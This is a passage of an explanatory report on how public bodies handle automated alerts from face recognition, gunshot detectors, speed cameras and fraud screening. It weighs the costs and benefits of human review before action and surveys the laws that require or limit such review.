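# Unreviewed automated alerts in public bodies: their effect on procedures and budgets, and the case for human sign-off

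## How an alert becomes an action, and where a person can step in

An automated alert, or flag, is a message that software sends when a person, place or event meets its criteria for attention. Public bodies now receive many of them. A camera matches a passing face to a list of wanted people, a tax computer marks a return as possible fraud, and a microphone on a lamp post picks up a bang that resembles a gunshot. In some institutions, an official looks at each alert before anyone acts on it. An alert is unreviewed if a patrol car leaves or a fine goes out before any person has examined the case. People disagree about when this is acceptable and how it affects an institution's staffing, records, budget and rules over the years.

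### One alert, start to finish

An alert passes through up to five stages: detection, notification, review, action and record. Face recognition at railway stations is a useful example because British police have written down the steps.

British Transport Police, the force for the railways, began a six-month pilot in London in February 2026. Officers first draw up a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts. Cameras cover part of a station concourse, and software compares each face with the list (detection) and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software notifies an officer. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, defines this notification as an alert. An officer then reviews the alert, a step called "adjudication", by comparing the image with the person and deciding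 whether to approach, allowing for things like dim light or a lowered head. The resulting action is a conversation and possibly an arrest. The force deletes the images behind an alert within 24 hours and keeps the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, while a deployment record sets out the statistics and outcomes. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* uses the same definitions, so they also apply outside the police.

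The same software mistake has different consequences depending on when somebody catches it. The glossary calls it a "false alert" if the operator rejects the match on screen, in which case the commuter walks on without knowing. It is a "confirmed false alert" if an officer stops the commuter and only then finds out that it's the wrong person.

Missed cases are harder to track because the software produces no alert to review or record when it fails to match a wanted person. To measure how often this happens, police have to put their own staff on a test watchlist, send them into the crowd, and count how many the system picks out.

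The record of a decision can also remain after officials retract the decision. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) looks at Dutch child benefit and income tax, where computers make most of the decisions and pass the results to other agencies. When officials retracted a decision, they could not delete the code the system had already stored for it. They could only attach a note saying the code was wrong, and by then another agency's computer might have used it.

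### Four places to put the reviewer

An institution can have a person examine each case before it acts, examine cases afterwards, examine a sample, or examine nothing.

The station officer's comparison of the face is an example of review before action. Sign-off goes further by requiring a named person to examine the case and approve it before the institution may act.

Dutch speeding fines are an example of review after action. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how a roadside camera photographs the number plate, clerical staff load the data, and the computers of a central collection agency turn the files into fines and send them out. A public prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. Few drivers do, so almost all fines go unreviewed. This may be tolerable for a modest fine, but it would be much less so for an arrest.

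In sampling, staff check a random selection of alerts and work out what share were right. This does not help people outside the sample, but it gives managers an error rate, which the other arrangements supply only if someone counts the errors.

Real agencies mix these arrangements. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns each year, and that fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for an official. An alert there sends the return to a reviewer, which is mostly the cautious arrangement, but the official sees only the returns that the rules selected.

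Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which arrangement an institution actually uses. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after face recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, but she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The software's maker said that its product requires "independent corroboration" by trained professionals. On paper, that is review before action, but Vagle could not establish how much corroboration anyone did before the warrant.

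### Why most alerts about rare things are wrong

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 of them is someone it is looking for. That share is called the base rate. The agency's system catches 99% of those people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

The system correctly flags 990 of the 1,000 true cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 people, which adds 9,990 false positives. Of the 10,980 alerts in total, 990 are correct, so the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is 9%.

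Nothing has malfunctioned here. The 1% error rate applies to a group 999 times larger than the group that the 99% applies to. In symbols, with π for the base rate, s for the share of true cases caught and q for the share of other cases wrongly flagged:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges this into a more usable form. The ratio s/q measures how much more readily the system flags a true case than a false one. For at least half of all alerts to be right, it must be at least (1 − π)/π. In the example the ratio is 99 and the requirement is 999, so the system falls short by a factor of ten. Pollanen studies software that rates American defendants for the risk of violence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. Published evidence puts current tools at roughly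 2 to 6, which gives a precision between 6% and 16%. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change how defendants are ranked.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applies the point to mass screening of travellers, and concludes that even extremely accurate systems are guaranteed to produce many false positives. That is right about the absolute numbers if the crowd is big enough, but alerts about rare things are not always mostly wrong. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 face recognition alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25 were true. The false positive rate was 0.0003%. At that rate instead of 1%, the example above would produce about 3 wrong alerts rather than 9,990.

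So q matters enormously, and "99% accurate" says very little until somebody states what the 1% is a percentage of.

Even a true match often doesn't lead to an arrest. Those 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives the outcomes of individual deployments. In the first four that January, cameras detected an estimated 60,990 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them false. Officers made 15 arrests, took some other action on 4 alerts, and took no action on the other 14. Someone still has to judge whether a correct match calls for action, because the similarity score doesn't include that information.

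The yield was even lower on the railways. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the pilot cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. That error rate is about as good as the Metropolitan Police's. The most likely explanation for the lack of arrests is that very few people on the watchlist walked past.

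### What the threshold has to do with staffing

Someone has to read the alerts, and at 15 minutes each, the 10,980 alerts in the example take 2,745 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one official. About 2,500 of those hours are spent on people the agency is not looking for.

The agency can raise the threshold instead. Suppose a stricter setting catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Alerts drop to 1,899, of which 900 are correct, so precision rises to 47%. Reading them takes 475 hours, but the agency now misses 100 true cases instead of 10. These figures are invented, but the direction of the changes is realistic.

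An agency that sets its alert threshold first must then find the staff to review the alerts, while an agency with a fixed headcount will look for a threshold its staff can keep up with. The second agency can miss 90 more true cases without anyone having considered whether that was acceptable. If an agency can neither hire more staff nor accept a higher threshold, its only remaining option is to stop reading the alerts.

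Alert thresholds based on everyday traits are especially easy to trigger. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) builds a screening system from census records for 30,162 people, using fifteen yes-or-no indicators such as self-employment, long working hours or a graduate degree. The system flags anyone who matches at least a set number of them. The data contain no real targets, so every flag is false. Based on the frequencies in the paper, the average person matches at least 1.8 indicators, so a threshold of one or two would flag a large part of the population.

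Staff can estimate a threshold's precision by checking a random sample of alerts, which takes less time than reviewing them all. In the example, checking 400 alerts would take 100 hours and give an estimate of about 9%, plus or minus 3 percentage points, but the other 10,580 alerts would remain unread. The sample also wouldn't show how many cases the system missed. The 10 missed cases are among the 989,020 people it did not flag, and a random sample of 1,000 of those people would have about a 1% chance of including one.

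Reviewing every alert adds a second test, applied to a group with a much higher share of true cases than the one the software screened. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the correct alerts and wrongly approve 10% of the incorrect ones. The agency then acts on about 940 correct alerts and 999 incorrect ones, and precision (the share of alerts acted on that are correct) rises from 9% to 48%. This gain depends on reviewers having information or judgement that the software lacked. It is lost to the extent that they accept the software's output without enough checking (automation bias) or stop paying attention after too many wrong alerts (alert fatigue).

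### What changes in the institution

An alert system can change work across an organisation, beyond the task it takes over. Researchers who studied cockpit automation used the term "substitution myth" for the expectation that automation replaces a task and leaves everything else unchanged. Pilots with an autopilot did a different job, rather than the old one with fewer steps. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) applies this idea to police work, using Chicago's gunshot alerts as the case. Two older studies describe how automation changes jobs in public bodies.

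For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years with the Los Angeles Police Department, interviewing and observing 75 people. She distinguishes databases that officers query from systems that alert them. Officers query a database when they already have a suspicion, for example by running a number plate at a traffic stop. To set up an alert, an officer draws a boundary on a map or names a person or a car, and then gets a phone message whenever a new warrant or plate reading matches. Dispatch centres used to send out word of urgent incidents and suspects, but in the divisions that had adopted the new tools, Brayne saw notifications go out with relatively little human involvement. One captain liked being able to "throw the net out" and get on with other work.

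Brayne rates the shift as moderate. Alerts supplemented queries but did not replace them, and people still chose what the system should look for. Many officers were unimpressed by the department's crime forecasts and said they already knew where the crime was. The department was also unusual, and Brayne picked it because it was ahead of others in its use of data.

Bovens and Zouridis describe a more complete change, in agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under detailed law. Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had wide discretion, and used it oddly: a girl might get less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the 1960s. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a new law in 1986 a person assessed an application only if the student objected. The discretion had moved to the people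 who design the system. They decide how to define a vague term in the statute, and their answer then applies to everyone at once. (An administrative court later rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses.)

The law changed as well. When the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990, it moved them from criminal law, which required an individual judgement, to administrative law, with fixed amounts. Prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. This change required legislators' agreement as well as software. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to what they call "decision-making factories", and they left open whether policing would follow. Writing with van Eck in 2020, they still made no general claim about the police, but they observed that algorithms were determining where forces sent their officers.

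These studies suggest that alerts shape an institution in four ways. First, answering them takes staff away from other work, a problem police already knew from burglar alarms. Second, acting on alerts can create the data behind later ones. In Los Angeles, each police stop added a point to a person's risk score, and a high score made further stops more likely. Third, once a budget assumes the savings or revenue that alerts should bring, checking them more carefully creates a shortfall. Fourth, legislators or managers may rewrite procedures to suit what the system can process.

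There are three positions on how public bodies should handle automated alerts. The first is to act on alerts without checking each case and correct mistakes afterwards, on the grounds that the delay and staff time needed for checking are a greater burden than the errors. The second is to require sign-off, so that a named person examines and approves each case before the body acts on it. The third is that case-by-case approval is not enough, because the threshold, the budget and the records already determine most of what the reviewer sees, so the controls must bind the institution itself.

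## The case for acting on alerts without reviewing each one

Most people who defend acting on unreviewed alerts run a police force, a fraud department, a treasury, or a company that sells the sensors. They argue that checking every case also costs money and harms people, and that the comparison should include this. They don't usually claim that the software is always right.

### Events that end quickly and events that nobody reports

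A gunshot victim can die within minutes. In one case in Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter microphones produced an alert 47 seconds before a 911 call came in, and officers reached a badly wounded victim in under four minutes and stopped the bleeding. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025) quotes an account that describes it as plausible, though uncertain, that the quicker response saved the victim's life.

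However, human reviewers listen to the sound before these alerts go to the police, typically within a minute of the bang. The need for speed is therefore an argument only against reviews that take longer than the event. It doesn't apply to speeding tickets, which arrive by post.

Software also detects incidents that nobody reports. In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026), Ralph Clark, chief executive of the company that makes ShotSpotter, complains that most gunfire incidents are "neither known nor responded to". He relies on a 2016 study by economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, who found that only 12% of gunfire incidents in Washington and Oakland led to a 911 call about shots. The incidents in that study came from ShotSpotter's own sensors. If a third of those incidents were really fireworks or backfiring engines, and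 callers reported only real shots, the true rate would still be only 18%.

Fraud departments have the same difficulty, since no victim reports a parent who moves abroad and keeps claiming Child Benefit. HMRC, the UK tax authority, estimates fraud and error in that benefit at £270 million a year. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reports that HMRC matched claims against airline data to find people who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. A 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments.

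The software's ability to detect unreported events is a good reason to run it, but a weaker reason to skip review, because an official can check an alert about an unreported event as easily as any other. It becomes an argument against review only when there are more alerts than staff can read, and the dispute is then about the cost of reviewing them.

### The same rule for every driver

Officials treat similar cases differently. Dutch grant officers, for example, gave a girl less money because she could sew. There is better evidence of this inconsistency among traffic police.

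*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) estimated how often American police officers ticket drivers they stop for speeding instead of giving them a warning. For a typical man in his twenties, the estimate was 72% if he was white, 75% if Black and 77% if Hispanic. Those gaps are small, and perhaps the groups were driving at different speeds.

A later study, *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), dealt with that doubt by using location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which showed how fast each driver was going whether or not an officer was nearby. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. In its summary of the study, the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, suggests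 that speed cameras could reduce this selective enforcement, but warns that the result may not hold outside Florida or Lyft.

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024) compared the racial mix of drivers on individual Chicago roads with the mix of people ticketed by cameras and stopped by police. On a road where half the drivers are Black and half are white, Black drivers would get 54% of the camera tickets but about 70% of the police stops, NBC Chicago reported. The comparison is inexact because a speed camera records one offence, while officers stop drivers for several. It also covers only roads that have cameras. A city that put most of its cameras in one neighbourhood would ticket people there more often, even if each camera worked without bias.

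All three studies concern officers on the road, who can see the driver and choose whom to stop. A clerk who checks a photograph of a number plate has much less opportunity to show favouritism. Consistency is therefore a strong reason not to hand speed enforcement back to patrol officers, but a rather weak reason not to have someone check each ticket before it goes out.

### What a check costs

Whether review is worth its cost depends on a few quantities. It pays if

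e·d·h > c + (1 − e)·w·b

On the left, e is the share of alerts that are wrong, d is the share of wrong alerts that the reviewer catches, and h is the harm of acting on a wrong alert. On the right, c is the cost of a review, w is the share of correct alerts that the reviewer dismisses, and b is the benefit of acting on a correct alert.

Baltimore's speed cameras brought in $48 million in ticket revenue over about three years, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket*. At $40 each, that is 1.2 million paid tickets, or roughly 1,100 a day. If police spent five minutes checking each one, the work would fill more than eleven eight-hour shifts every day. Suppose an hour of police time costs $50, 5% of tickets are wrong, and officers catch every mistake without dismissing any correct tickets. Checking 100 tickets would then cost about $420 and save drivers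 $200 in wrongful fines.

On those numbers the treasury is right, though counting the drivers' time and annoyance could change that. The answer changes quickly as the harm grows. If a wrongful week in jail counts as a $10,000 loss, the same five-minute check pays for itself when at least one alert in 2,400 is wrong.

Treasuries also look at what a system brings in, which for HMRC's travel data is a projected 14 times the outlay.

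### Speed cameras in practice

The speed camera is the best example in favour of acting on alerts without review because it measures the offence itself. Driving at 45 miles per hour in a 30 zone is illegal whatever the driver intended, whereas a fraud score only suggests that something may be wrong.

A speed camera photographs a car and its plate if the car's speed passes a threshold. New York City, which has over 2,000 cameras, can fine drivers up to $50 for going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit in a school zone, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* (2024). Baltimore set its threshold at 12. With this margin, a radar that reads 3 miles per hour too high will not produce a ticket for somebody driving at the limit.

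The city then sends a notice, and the recipient can pay or go to court. Reason's *Manufacturer: Speed Cameras Wrong Five Percent of the Time* notes that most American states presume the camera was accurate and require the driver to prove otherwise.

Some states nevertheless require a police officer to approve each ticket, because a court cannot cross-examine a radar unit. An officer who swears to having seen a violation in the images can serve as a witness and takes responsibility for the charge. When doubts arose about some of these sworn statements in Baltimore, the law professor Josh Blackman (2011) asked in *Baltimore Confrontation Clause Problem?* whether they raised an issue under the accused's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. That right applies to criminal prosecutions, so a state can weaken the objection by making the ticket a civil matter, much as the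 Netherlands moved its speeding fines into administrative law.

Officer James Fowler died in a car accident in September 2010, yet his signature appeared on a Baltimore red-light camera ticket for a violation in January 2011. WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011) reported that about 2,000 tickets might have the same fault. The police blamed a glitch at the company that ran the cameras and said their internal copies named the officer who had done the review. If so, an officer did review the images, but drivers could not tell from the ticket which one. Reason's *Red-Light Tickets Based on Fraud, Says Lawsuit* described a more serious allegation in Riverdale Park, Maryland, where a lawsuit accused a camera contractor's employees of approving speeding tickets under an officer's name without his knowledge.

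Some of Baltimore's speed cameras made errors. In 2012 a lawyer named Daniel Doty got a speeding ticket for a car that was stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. City policy required a review of every camera ticket, but the police department had said that one officer could review up to 1,200 in a day, according to Vermont Public's *Video speed camera nabs car sitting at red light* (2012). That allows 24 seconds per ticket over an eight-hour shift.

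Baltimore estimated that 0.25% of its speed camera tickets were wrong, while its contractor, Xerox, admitted to 5% and blamed "human error" for letting obvious mistakes through. A consultant's audit put the rate above 10%, according to Reason's *Baltimore Secret Audit Found Speed Camera Error Rate 40 Times Higher*, and the public learned of the audit only because the Baltimore Sun obtained a copy. In the Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), a spokesman called the audit "inconclusive" and said the city had already shut the cameras down, voided the wrong tickets and paid refunds.

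The review requirement was in force the whole time and did not stop the errors, which gives some support to the case for unreviewed alerts. A faulty radar also tends to produce the same error repeatedly, so it may be cheaper to test the cameras than to read a million tickets. Baltimore had only 83 cameras, of which at least seven were prone to false readings, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). Critics can reply that 24 seconds is too short for a proper review, and that anyone who looked carefully at Doty's car would have seen that it wasn't moving.

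Testing the machines also takes diligence. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* found that the city had overpaid its contractor by $107,483 for cameras that were relocated, inactive or offline. The city could not check the invoices because the contractor had not listed the cameras it was billing for.

Appeals were a poor way to expose Baltimore's errors. The city dropped Doty's ticket before he could argue his case, and the judge refused to award him costs, according to ABA Journal's *City Dismisses $40 Speeding Ticket re Litigator's Motionless Car*. Many people would rather pay $40 than spend a morning in traffic court, even if they had done nothing wrong, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the tickets are right.

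Reversal works much better when the city doesn't wait for an appeal. When Baltimore relaunched its cameras in 2017, a new contractor sent duplicate tickets to 962 people on the first day, and the city forgave the tickets. Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017) reported that the error came from an extra manual review, which the contractor had added as a quality check and after which it submitted the file twice.

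Baltimore now has more than 150 speed cameras. NYU Tandon's *Speed cameras across Baltimore are issuing fewer tickets* reports that fines in 2025 were running 30% below their 2021 level and that crashes had fallen by the same amount. This doesn't prove the cameras caused the improvement, but NYU Tandon researchers linked New York's cameras to a 14% drop in crashes.

### When a reviewer dismisses a correct alert

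The Baltimore calculation assumed that reviewers never discard a correct alert. In the earlier example of a million screened people, reviewers discarded about 50 of the 990 correct alerts. Such losses are hard to see because someone whom a discarded alert might have protected will probably never hear of it, whereas a driver with a wrong ticket can complain.

In one such case that became public, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence. This was in June 2025. The company sent the account to human reviewers and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and then herself. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral.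 Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities (*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert*, Fortune, 2026).

On this account, the software raised an alert, people reviewed it, and the review ended without a warning to the police. The reviewers may not have been at fault. British Columbia is suing the company and alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that management refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested the claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a similar Wall Street Journal report, in which about a dozen employees discussed going to the police and management decided against it. If that is right, the reviewers read the alert well, and the failure lay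 with management or with the rule it applied.

No one can say what would have happened if the software had reported straight to the police. The province's lawyers argue that one telephone call could have prevented the attack, but the police would still have had to decide what to do, and OpenAI has not published the conversations. It is also unclear how many harmless users the software would have reported. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but published no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

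Neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government responded by asking for less review. OpenAI brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases and stopped expecting users to name a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. The minister wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

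### Where the case is strongest

The case for acting on alerts without review is strongest when the system measures something objective, the consequence is small and reversible, and an effective appeal costs no more than the penalty. A speeding ticket from a well-tested camera meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only if the driver can contest it without giving up a day's work.

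Gunshot alerts are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because officers sent to a scene can leave again but may also use deadly force there. In Chicago in March 2021, officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert and a 911 call chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo, and one of them fatally shot him less than a second after he had been holding a gun. VerBruggen argues that the technology supplies information and does not dictate how police respond. This is a fair defense of the technology, but a police force deciding whether to act on unreviewed alerts has to count its officers' responses among the consequences.

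HMRC's travel checks show how a reversible decision can still do harm. By October 2025, in the first full rollout, the department had suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants. By the following April it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. HMRC can restore payments, but families still have bills to pay in the meantime, and it could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stops the money. This gives the family, who know whether they have left the country, the first chance to correct a mistake before payments stop.

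## The case for human approval before action, and the laws that require it

HMRC gives a month's notice but leaves the family to correct the alert. Privacy lawyers, civil liberties groups and data protection authorities tend to favour human sign-off, where an official corrects the alert before the payment stops or the patrol car leaves. Their arguments don't all support the same kind of check, and the laws also differ in the kind they require.

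### Catching the mistake in time

If an official cancels a mistaken speeding ticket before it goes out, the driver never hears about it. Once the agency has acted, correcting the mistake takes much more work, as Angela Lipps and the Dutch tax officials found.

Critics of human sign-off usually object that reviewers catch few errors. Baltimore required a review of every ticket and still sent out thousands of wrong ones, and experiments on reviewers have given mixed results. Supporters of sign-off blame the short review time, 24 seconds per ticket, so they must also accept paying for longer reviews.

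Even with more time, a reviewer can catch an error only if something in the file points to it. An HMRC official who sees a flight out of the country and no flight back cannot tell that the family came home by ferry unless someone asks them or finds another record. Whether sign-off prevents harm therefore depends a good deal on what the reviewer can find out, and a rule that merely requires "a human" doesn't specify that.

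### Somebody to answer for the decision

If an officer has approved an action, a court can ask that officer why, a complainant knows who was responsible, and a manager who sees the same mistake three times knows whom to retrain. When the software's output leads straight to action, the agency can blame the supplier, and the supplier can point to its terms of use, as the maker of the face recognition software did in Lipps's case.

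But approvers can account for little of a decision if they don't know why the software raised the alert. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) describes testimony from a deportation officer at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The officer's unit used ELITE, a program from the software company Palantir, to pick places to raid. ELITE maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be right. The officer did not know what evidence the program's recommendations rested on, and so could not have explained to a court why the unit raided a particular place.

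Critics add that requiring a signature can protect senior officials, because the clerk who approves 200 alerts a day takes the blame for a threshold they set. An agency can reduce both problems by making the approver write down which facts, apart from the alert itself, justified the action. That slows each approval and doesn't change who sets the threshold.

### Hearing the person's circumstances

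Software can process only the facts its designers built it to handle. After the Netherlands automated its speeding fines, for instance, drivers no longer received a reduction when a road sign was missing.

American constitutional law has dealt for decades with whether the government must hear people before it acts against them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because people who live on that money cannot wait for an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it ruled that a later hearing was enough for disability benefits. Courts since then have weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the probable value of an extra safeguard against its cost to the government. These factors are close to the quantities in the formula for whether a review is worth its cost.

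One objection is that officials who listen to people's circumstances also favour some people over others, as the Florida speeding tickets suggest. Another is that hearing someone doesn't require an official to sign off on the alert. HMRC's notice period lets claimants respond whether or not an official has examined the alert. The argument for hearing people therefore supports a right to reply more directly than it supports approval by an official, although somebody still has to read the reply.

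That person also needs the power to act on it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, has said that ICE officials described a match by their face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as "definitive". Laperruque quotes Thompson's account that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as an alien. If so, the officer can hear the person out and still disregard the evidence.

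### Suspicion about a person or about a type

Police in most democracies need a reason to suspect someone before they stop or arrest them. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a US officer has had to be able to point to specific facts that justify a stop. Laperruque calls it "synthetic suspicion" when the reason comes from software. The main example is a US Border Patrol program that scans number plate records and marks vehicles as suspicious based on where and how they have travelled. Officers then pull those vehicles over.

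In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a puzzle that shows what might be wrong with acting on an unreviewed alert, even when the alert is probably right. A thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, so there is a 50.1% chance that a spectator picked at random got in without paying. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a case against that spectator. They know nothing about the person except that he or she was there. An alert based on a travel pattern has the same structure and, when real cases are rare, usually worse odds.

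All suspicion relies on generalisations. An officer who stops a man for walking away quickly has a theory about people who walk away quickly, and has probably never tested it. It would be odd to allow that hunch but forbid software that flagged drivers with a measured precision of 60%. Supporters of individual suspicion can reply that the officer at least saw this man do something, and that a good reviewer looks for a fact that would probably be different if the person were innocent. This helps, but it doesn't explain why an innocent person should prefer the hunch to the software.

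The argument matters much less for a watchlist, because a warrant already names a suspect and the only question after an alert is whether the person flagged is that suspect.

### Approval as a limit on numbers

Ten officials who spend 15 minutes on each case can approve about 70,000 actions a year. Without approval, the number of actions depends on the alert threshold, which an agency can change in an afternoon.

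Some defenders of sign-off see this ceiling as a benefit. Justice Samuel Alito made a related point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks took a large team and police had to reserve it for important cases.

However, a ceiling of this kind stops useful actions along with harmful ones. A government that wants to act against more people can also raise the ceiling by hiring more reviewers or giving each case less time. Extra hiring shows up in a budget, where a parliament can argue about it, but shorter reviews may not be recorded anywhere.

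### Laws about decisions without a person

The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person still has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result.

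The third exception matters most for public bodies because it lets a parliament authorise a tax office, for example, to act on unreviewed alerts, as long as the law contains suitable safeguards. The article also applies only to decisions about a person. A gunshot alert that sends a patrol car to a street corner may not count as one, even if officers then stop someone there.

The word "solely" leaves another gap, since an agency could try to avoid the article by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed a related gap in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the bank had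 made the decision and it had only supplied a number. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny making any decision, while the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a public office that receives a fraud score from elsewhere and nearly always follows it. It is less clear how heavily an official must rely on a score before the rule applies. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with a poor score. Few agencies publish how often their staff overrule an alert, so an outsider would struggle to prove that they follow alerts as consistently.

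Police work is mostly covered by the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions with safeguards. These must include at least a right to obtain human intervention. This right protects people less than mandatory human sign-off would, because they have to know about a decision before they can ask for intervention, and by then the police may have acted.

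UK law had the same general bar on significant, solely automated decisions as the GDPR until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most of these decisions but keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" means, beyond telling organisations to consider how far they reached the decision through profiling, and it lets ministers fill in the rest by regulation. Police can sometimes skip the safeguards, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The British rules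 therefore mostly provide for review after action and, outside those police cases, only for people who ask.

### Laws about oversight of the software

The EU AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the product. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, border control, schools and benefit offices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each alert, so an agency could satisfy it with one trained supervisor watching a system that issues thousands.

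The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, but if it did, a London station where one officer compares the faces would need a second person to compare them too. According to the Act's explanatory text, one of the two can be the system's operator, and an entry in the system's log may be enough to record each check. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person if they consider the requirement disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where public bodies have the most reason to use the technology.

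The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. The Act's separate ban on some forms of crime prediction is already in force.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, monitoring, suitable human oversight and a way to appeal, and they must stop using systems that don't comply. Agencies decide what oversight is suitable, and the memo doesn't require approval before each action. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a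 requirement in writing, and national security systems are exempt. The memo also doesn't cover city police forces or state benefit offices, the bodies most Americans are likely to deal with.

### Air passengers: a law that requires a check of every match

EU law on air passengers goes much further. *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or the PNR ("passenger name record") Directive, requires airlines to send their booking records to a Passenger Information Unit in the country of arrival or departure. They send them 24 to 48 hours before a flight leaves and again when boarding has closed. The records can include names, routes, payment details, seats and baggage, and nobody has verified them.

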